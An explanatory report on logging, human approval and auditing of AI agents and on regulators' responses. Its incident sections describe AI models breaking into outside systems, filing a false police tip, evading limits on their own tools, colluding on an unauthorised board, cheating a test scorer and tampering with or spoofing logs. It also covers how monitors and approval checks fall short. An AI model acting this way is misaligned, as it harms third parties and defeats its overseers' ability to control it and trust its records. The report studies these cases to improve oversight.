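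Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its office programs, needs no extra setup for audit logging if the organisation already has auditing switched on. But each log entry shows only that a conversation took place and which files it accessed, according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators. The text of most chats is stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, as Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* describes, and a separate policy determines when it is deleted. An investigator may therefore find a record of a conversation whose text has been deleted.

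OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the format in which programs report what they are doing, and both coding agents use it to export their logs. Its conventions for generative AI are meant to give the same event the same name in every product, but *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development". Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing such data, lists nine types of operation, including calling a model, starting an agent and executing a tool, but none is an approval. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the conventions have no field for a human approval and no way to link one to the action it authorised.

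| | Claude Code | Codex | Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit | Prompt, model request, decision or tool result | Prompt, decision, tool result or network connection | Interaction, with the files it touched | Model call, tool call or other operation |
| On by default | No | Export: no | Yes, if auditing is on | Depends on the product |
| Wording of prompts and answers | Only if the customer switches it on | Export: prompts only if switched on; compliance logs: yes | Stored separately | Optional |
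| Retention | Customer decides | Compliance logs: 30 days; exports: customer decides | 180 days by default | Not covered |
| Human approval as a separate event | Yes | Yes | Not in the entry for a conversation | No |

The shared standard has no approval event, so Anthropic and OpenAI each had to create their own. A company that uses both Claude Code and Codex will have to translate between two sets of labels before it can compare how its staff supervise the two agents. The labels also group decisions differently. Codex has separate labels for approval by a user, by a rule and by an automated reviewer, while Claude Code's documentation puts decisions that follow from the permission mode under "config".

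If an agent falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, its deployer has to keep logs for at least six months. OpenAI's compliance platform keeps data for 30 days, so the deployer would have to keep downloading it. Microsoft's default of 180 days is one to four days short of six calendar months, so a deployer that relied on it would delete its logs too early.

Log names can also be misleading. According to OpenAI, the "audit logs" for its programming platform record administrative events, such as the creation of access keys, but not what an agent did with those keys. A customer asked about human oversight would need to provide a different log.

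According to Kainan and Hershman, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, calls for audit logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Claude Code's default log of the approved email includes the account, the time and the outcome but not the parameters, so it would not meet this security standard until the administrator turned on more detailed logging.

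*Traccia* (2026), a proposed platform built on OpenTelemetry, adds the reviewer's identity, decision and comments to a system's traces. But the reviewer sees a trace only after the system has acted, so any decision about a sent email is a review after the fact, even if the field is called "approval".

### How often people say yes

Anthropic has published most of the available data on how people answer permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. The difference suggests that people who rarely object to a single command object more often when they can see what the agent intends to do overall. It does not prove that they stop reading individual requests, since most commands are routine and a plan contains more to disagree with.

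A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic does not say how many users these figures cover.

The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

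| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The programmer Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant confirmation prompts but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were working in a test environment rather than their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than people at work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether a particular person is a good reviewer. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful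 action that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Independent studies reach similar conclusions but rely on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said there was "no way" to go through them all. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the freedom developers give their agents varies much more between developers than between tasks, and recommends that teams agree on permissions together. It leaves others to test its hypothesis that people review requests less closely as they accumulate in a session, which is consistent with the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment.

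People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be monitoring it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for those with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a prompt and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, that is a move from a gate to a switch.

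That reading is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users made almost a third of interruptions to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17 per cent because the agent was slow or doing too much. Counting interruptions therefore overstates how often people catch dangerous actions.

The study also examined 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents and found that 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. An AI model classified the calls from their text, so the figure does not capture human review done later in another program, and it may include calls that mention approval when none was given. All the data come from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026.

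Since August 2026, auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its own staff's Codex sessions. When OpenAI's security software raises an alert, another AI agent reads the Codex log first and passes its analysis to the security team. Logs from sessions with automated review may contain thousands of approvals and few human decisions, so an organisation that wants to demonstrate oversight will need records of how it chose the reviewer's limits, how it tested the reviewer and how people responded to alerts.

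### What the approved email leaves open

Two works argue that even a complete log of this kind is inadequate. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion about what the person and the machine were each supposed to do, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture. In one of its examples, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, though a technical log could show that the chatbot had worked normally.

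The paper proposes a minimum record with six items. Applied to the email in the example, they might look like this:

| Item | For the approved email | In a log with full detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transition | The agent may now send, not just draft | Partly, as an accepted decision |
| Declared and observed role | The employee wanted a summary; the agent also chose which complaints to include | No |
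| Oversight checkpoint | What the employee saw and decided before sending | The decision, but not the screen |
| Repair episode | The employee corrects a misunderstanding | Only somewhere in the conversation |
| Grounding signal | A sign that both meant the same consultant | Only somewhere in the conversation |
| Final decision ownership | The person who answers for sending it | No, only whose account it was |

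The second and last items would be the most useful in a dispute but are the hardest to automate. A program can record a click, but someone has to decide what role the agent was supposed to have and who answers for the result. If the agent's own model fills in these fields, a person has to check those entries too.

Janssen proposes two requirements for a record that can settle a yes-or-no question of fact. The record must classify events in legally relevant terms, which Janssen calls "typing", and it must include the relation between events on which the answer depends. Suppose a data protection authority asks whether customers' personal data left the travel company. The log shows that the agent read a file and later sent an email. The authority also needs to know whether the file contained personal data and the address was outside the company (typing), and whether the summary included data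 from the file (relation). If it asks whether the employee was allowed to share the data, it needs the employee's permissions at 09:00:24.

An investigator could often work this out from the full text of the email, the company's list of data sources and its staff records. That would satisfy Janssen, who accepts any equivalent form of the information. But the criterion then looks almost trivial, because it only requires a record to contain the facts someone needs from it. Janssen acknowledges this objection and has planned an experiment to test it, but there are no results yet. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one with a plain log, one with a log that also shows how data flowed, and one with a log that shows both the flow and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial.

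The interaction-trace paper argues that ordinary logs do not satisfy Article 12 in high-risk work shared between people and AI. This is a bold reading, because Article 12 does not specify what most logs must contain. Janssen claims, more cautiously, that a log can satisfy the wording of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that oversight under Article 14 was possible.

Neither set of fields would show whether the employee should have approved the email. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, explain why a single approval can be reasonable even when the sequence is not. Reading the complaints and emailing a consultant are each allowed, but doing one after the other is a breach, and the person who clicks "Yes" may see only the email. Kaptein and colleagues want software to evaluate the whole sequence of actions before asking a person for approval,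 and then to show that person the relevant history. In the example, the request could have read, "This email contains text from a file with customers' names." The log would then contain better evidence of what the employee knew.

### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence if the organisation under investigation could have edited it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it.

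A toy version shows the principle. Give each event a number, multiply the previous code by seven, add the event's number and keep the last two digits:

| Event | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Employee A approves the email | 35 | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119 | 19 |
| The agent sends the email | 58 | 7 × 19 + 58 = 191 | 91 |

If someone later changes the approver to employee B, with the number 36, the second code becomes 20 and the third becomes 98. Anyone who wrote down the original 91 can tell that the log has changed. In this toy version, a forger could also alter the last event to make the third code 91 again. With a real function such as SHA-256, finding a replacement that gives the same code is practically impossible.

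An easier option for the forger is to recalculate the whole chain and present 98 as the correct code. The chain protects against this only if somebody outside the forger's control has kept the 91. The system in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) prevents an AI agent from changing its own history, but Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the storage and rebuild the log. To make its log convincing, a company therefore has to send the latest code to an outsider regularly, for example every hour. It could still rewrite the entries since the last delivery.

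Zhang uses a Merkle tree, a branching version of the chain. To check one entry, an auditor needs only one code for each level of branching, instead of recalculating every later entry as in a simple chain. With 10,000 entries there are 14 levels, so at 32 bytes per code the proof is 448 bytes. Two million entries would need 21 levels, or 672 bytes. The company could prove to an authority that the approval of this one email is in the log without handing over anyone else's entries.

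Even a perfect chain proves only that the entries have not changed since somebody fixed the code. The entries may have been false when the system wrote them, someone else may have been using employee A's account, and events may be missing, as one email was in Zhao's example. A's approval of the email also looks the same in the chain whether or not A read it first.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* overstates the need for tamper-proof logs. It concedes that Article 12 does not require them but argues that a log someone could silently alter has no value as evidence. Its author is developing a product that signs logs. An ordinary log can still be persuasive if it matches records the company does not control, such as the consultant's copy of the email.

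### What detailed logs cost

Storage is rarely the main obstacle. An organisation that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, with 200 actions per session, produces two million log entries a day. The size of an entry depends mostly on whether it includes the text the agent read and wrote.

| Size of an entry | Per day | In six months (182.5 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 KB, without texts | 4 GB | 730 GB |
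| 50 KB, with texts | 100 GB | 18,250 GB, or about 18 TB |

The first total fits on an ordinary laptop. The second needs proper storage and backups, which a company that can pay for 10,000 agent sessions a day can probably afford.

Poor design can make the log much larger. Claude Code has a setting that saves each request to the model in full, and each request includes the whole conversation so far. If each of 100 requests adds 5 KB to the conversation, saving every addition once takes 500 KB. Saving the full conversation every time takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) KB, or about 25 MB, which is 50 times as much for the same information. Some customers also have a financial reason to log fewer events, because Microsoft charges for each audit record of other companies' AI applications.

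Reading the log takes far more work than storing it. At ten seconds per entry, reading two million entries a day would take about 5,600 hours, so the company would need almost 700 people working eight-hour days. One person could read a sample of one entry in every thousand in less than six hours. Most organisations will therefore read samples, search for particular events or, like OpenAI, have an AI model read the log first.

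### Logs as surveillance of staff

A log that shows how carefully people supervise an agent also records how they work. In the example, it contains when the employee started, the request, and how quickly they answered. Claude Code can also report each user's lines of code and active time, including time at the keyboard. A manager could use the same data to identify who types least or to check whether reviewers have enough time.

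Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the wider effect, in which an organisation reorganises work to make it recordable and people then adjust to the recording. In a survey of 100 practitioners, they found evidence that employees resist this kind of record-keeping. They build on an older theory of how computers track work, in which someone first breaks an activity into units that a machine can recognise. For human oversight, the units would be requests and clicks. An employee who discusses a risky change with a colleague for ten minutes and then clicks "Yes" leaves the same log entry as one who clicks without thinking. If managers judge staff by the log, the employee has a reason to skip the conversation and type a comment into the form instead.

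Surveillance can therefore make the logs less reliable. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the request open, as in the insurance example, and developers who dislike having their prompts stored may use a private account that the company does not log. But an employee blamed by a manager for an agent's mistake may welcome a log showing that a rule, not the employee, approved the action.

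*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging to find faults and to prepare for Article 12 of the AI Act. The log identified the customer organisation behind each use but not the individual overseer. Identifying the overseer would have meant changing how people log in, and could have conflicted with data protection. Outside biometric identification, the Act leaves companies some freedom to decide how precisely to identify their overseers.

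A company can reduce the conflict by recording more about risky actions and less about everything else. If ten of the 200 actions in a session need a person's approval, it could keep 50 KB for each of the ten, including what the person saw, and 2 KB for each of the rest. That comes to 880 KB per session and about 1.6 TB in six months, less than a tenth of the space needed to keep all the texts. Most of what employees wrote to the agent would stay out of the log. The company could also replace names with staff numbers that only an investigator can match to names, provided that managers cannot use the log to rank their staff.

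## Incidents at AI companies and what authorities asked for

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic also reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Most of this happened in tests and internal use, not in customer products, so it is poor evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave. The incidents do help show what logs can and cannot do. Both companies had detailed records of their models' actions, yet one of Anthropic's cases took two months to detect and report.

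### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did during one task, with an entry for each action. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It did so only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found three incidents and announced on 30 July that Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

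A routine check of a sample would probably have missed all three incidents. If each had taken up one run, a random 10 per cent sample of runs would have had a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of containing none of them. Sampling works for errors that happen every day, such as wrong rankings by a hiring tool. Finding a handful of serious events requires searching all the transcripts, and there are too many here to search without software.

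The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search, which identified four cases, all from tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

A person reading only the transcript could have made the same mistake as the model. The instructions in the file described a simulation, so an attack on a company's website could easily have looked like part of it. A separate record of network traffic would have shown that the connection was real, which is another reason to keep the independent second record that Zhao recommends.

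Researchers can also use transcripts to replay an incident under changed conditions. Anthropic altered one to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so the false instructions do not fully explain its behaviour. But Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that Claude never tried to conceal evidence. The company has published the transcript, and METR, which evaluates AI models, will carry out an initial eight-week review.

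### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic reported a set of cases that it considers much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on one of Claude's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that assessment.

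In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

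The police had the text of the tip during those two months, but nothing in it identified the sender as an AI model. Only Anthropic's records could connect the tip to the model. If the police had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent those months looking for a witness who did not exist.

The two-month delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the event and the time it took to decide whom to tell. A log of the model's actions cannot show how long each step took. To show that, Anthropic would need a record of its own review, including when a monitor flagged the transcript and when a person first opened it.

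### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI involved many more agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
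|---|---|
| 7 to 13 July | Period that OpenAI defined as relevant to the incident |
| Later in July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation; Euractiv reports the European Commission's first formal requests to AI developers |
| October | The Commission confirms requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| Early December | The Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies |

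OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and received no payment. In the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

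The material included the agents' transcripts and the messages on the board, far more than three people could read in six days. Even if all three had read messages for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message and no time for the transcripts, so they had to select material or have software search it.

The result is an account of what the agents did as a group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for several days to make the scoring software accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

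According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The true share may be higher, because the figure can include only the fakes they recognised. A hash chain would not expose entries that were false from the start, so an investigator needs records from systems the agents could not reach, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. They inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, but a model's written reasons may not be the real cause of its behaviour. The investigators also concentrated on one week, so they left earlier events mostly unexamined.

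The largest gap concerning human oversight is that the investigation examined the agents' behaviour. An account of the agents' messages cannot establish which warnings OpenAI's staff received between 7 and 13 July, who read them and how long that person took to act. Answering those questions would require the alert log, the duty roster and interviews with the people on shift.

OpenAI also controlled the access, including which period it covered. The NTSB, which investigated the Waymo school bus incident, has its own legal powers and does not need a company's invitation. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

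### The European Commission's questions

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, but its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models do. Developers must assess and reduce these models' risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

It first used them later that month. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Only the last question is directly about deployed systems. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI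 und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she described the requests as "addressing issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the speech and cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office had judged those documents insufficient.

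The most specific official account of the questions about the incidents is in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the two companies about:

- "all instances in which models breached containment";
- whether the EU was affected;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

A panel of independent scientists contributed some of the questions. The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The European Commission notes that the panel had discussed the same problem at a special meeting on 9 October. If a model's transcript reveals less about what the model is doing, even a careful reader may miss a problem.

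The word "all" makes the first question hard to answer. A company can answer it only by searching every transcript it has, including those from old tests, and the total depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic reported three cases after its first search and four after the much larger one. The Commission would need more information than the total itself to check whether it is correct.

The Commission did not ask for the transcripts themselves in any of these questions, although its power to demand information is probably broad enough to cover them. NHTSA demanded video of each incident from Waymo, which allowed the agency to compare the company's explanation with the record.

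A company that ignores a formal request risks a second one and then a fine. Breaching the rules themselves can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

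Such an investigation would face a legal obstacle because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that the incidents fall under this exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption applies less clearly to the false police tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

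### Which incidents reached the authorities

Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public, according to Foo (2026). OpenAI also filed a formal report on the Hugging Face break-in. It filed none on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a discussion board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, they targeted RubyGems, an online register of software, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw.

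OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The researchers may be wrong, or OpenAI's records from May could be too incomplete to settle the matter. An authority would need the records, or a description of which ones OpenAI had searched, to tell which.

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

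### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot".

Foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew before the attack, so records from the months before July could matter more than the messages the agents sent during the attack. It would help the state if, for example, somebody had read and dismissed an alert in May, while an unopened alert would raise the separate question of whether OpenAI had enough people to read its alerts. The state could demand such records if the case reaches discovery, though a court may refuse some of these demands, as the Workday case shows.

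### What the newer rules require

Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines for California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois. The only federal measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

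| Rule | Start | Main duty for this subject | Does the company have to hand over logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not with the report |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not with the report |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit of large developers | An auditor may need them |
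| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Internal safety team and outside auditor | Not settled |

No rule in the table requires a company to give an authority its log as a standard part of reporting an incident. SB 53 requires the report to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could meet all four requirements in one page, giving the state its conclusions from the log but none of the entries.

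The deadlines also start late. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it determines that one has occurred. A developer can therefore leave its transcripts unread for two months without missing either deadline. Counting from the event would be harsh, because a company cannot report what it does not yet know. A legislature could instead require developers to search their transcripts at fixed intervals and to state in each report when the event happened, when software flagged it and when a person first saw it.

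Many incidents would not qualify under SB 53, which mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The false police tip would fall well below that threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attempts to tamper with logs during ExploitGym might meet that description, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about the level of risk.

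Audits could go further than incident reports because an auditor can ask to see how a company handles its records before anything goes wrong. An auditor might pick ten alerts and trace each from the model's action to the person who dealt with it. Whether audits in Illinois will work this way depends on the access auditors get and the standard they apply.

Under the federal timetable, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should check.

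### What the companies say they changed

Anthropic now monitors its tests in real time with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories. The classifier looks for models that aggressively probe or try to leave the test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also run automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests run inside Anthropic's own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to unauthorized outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

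After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). IANS describes a narrower change, a restriction on some types of internet access. Anthropic also plans to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often, separately from those that accompany new models. According to Euractiv, OpenAI announced an internal framework in September that is meant to speed up its incident reporting, and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour at the same time.

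Cutting off web access is the simplest of these measures to verify, because a network log would show any connection. The classifier can stop an action faster than any person, but it is harder to judge because it catches only the kinds of behaviour it recognises, and a false tip typed into an ordinary web form may look like normal browsing. Anthropic could measure how often the classifier misses violations by planting known ones in its tests, as an insurer can plant wrong denials.

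Staff also have to review the alerts, and if the classifier raises hundreds a day, they may start to dismiss them as quickly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands. To check this, an auditor would need three timestamps for each alert: when the classifier blocked the action, when a person opened the alert, and when the company informed any affected outsiders.
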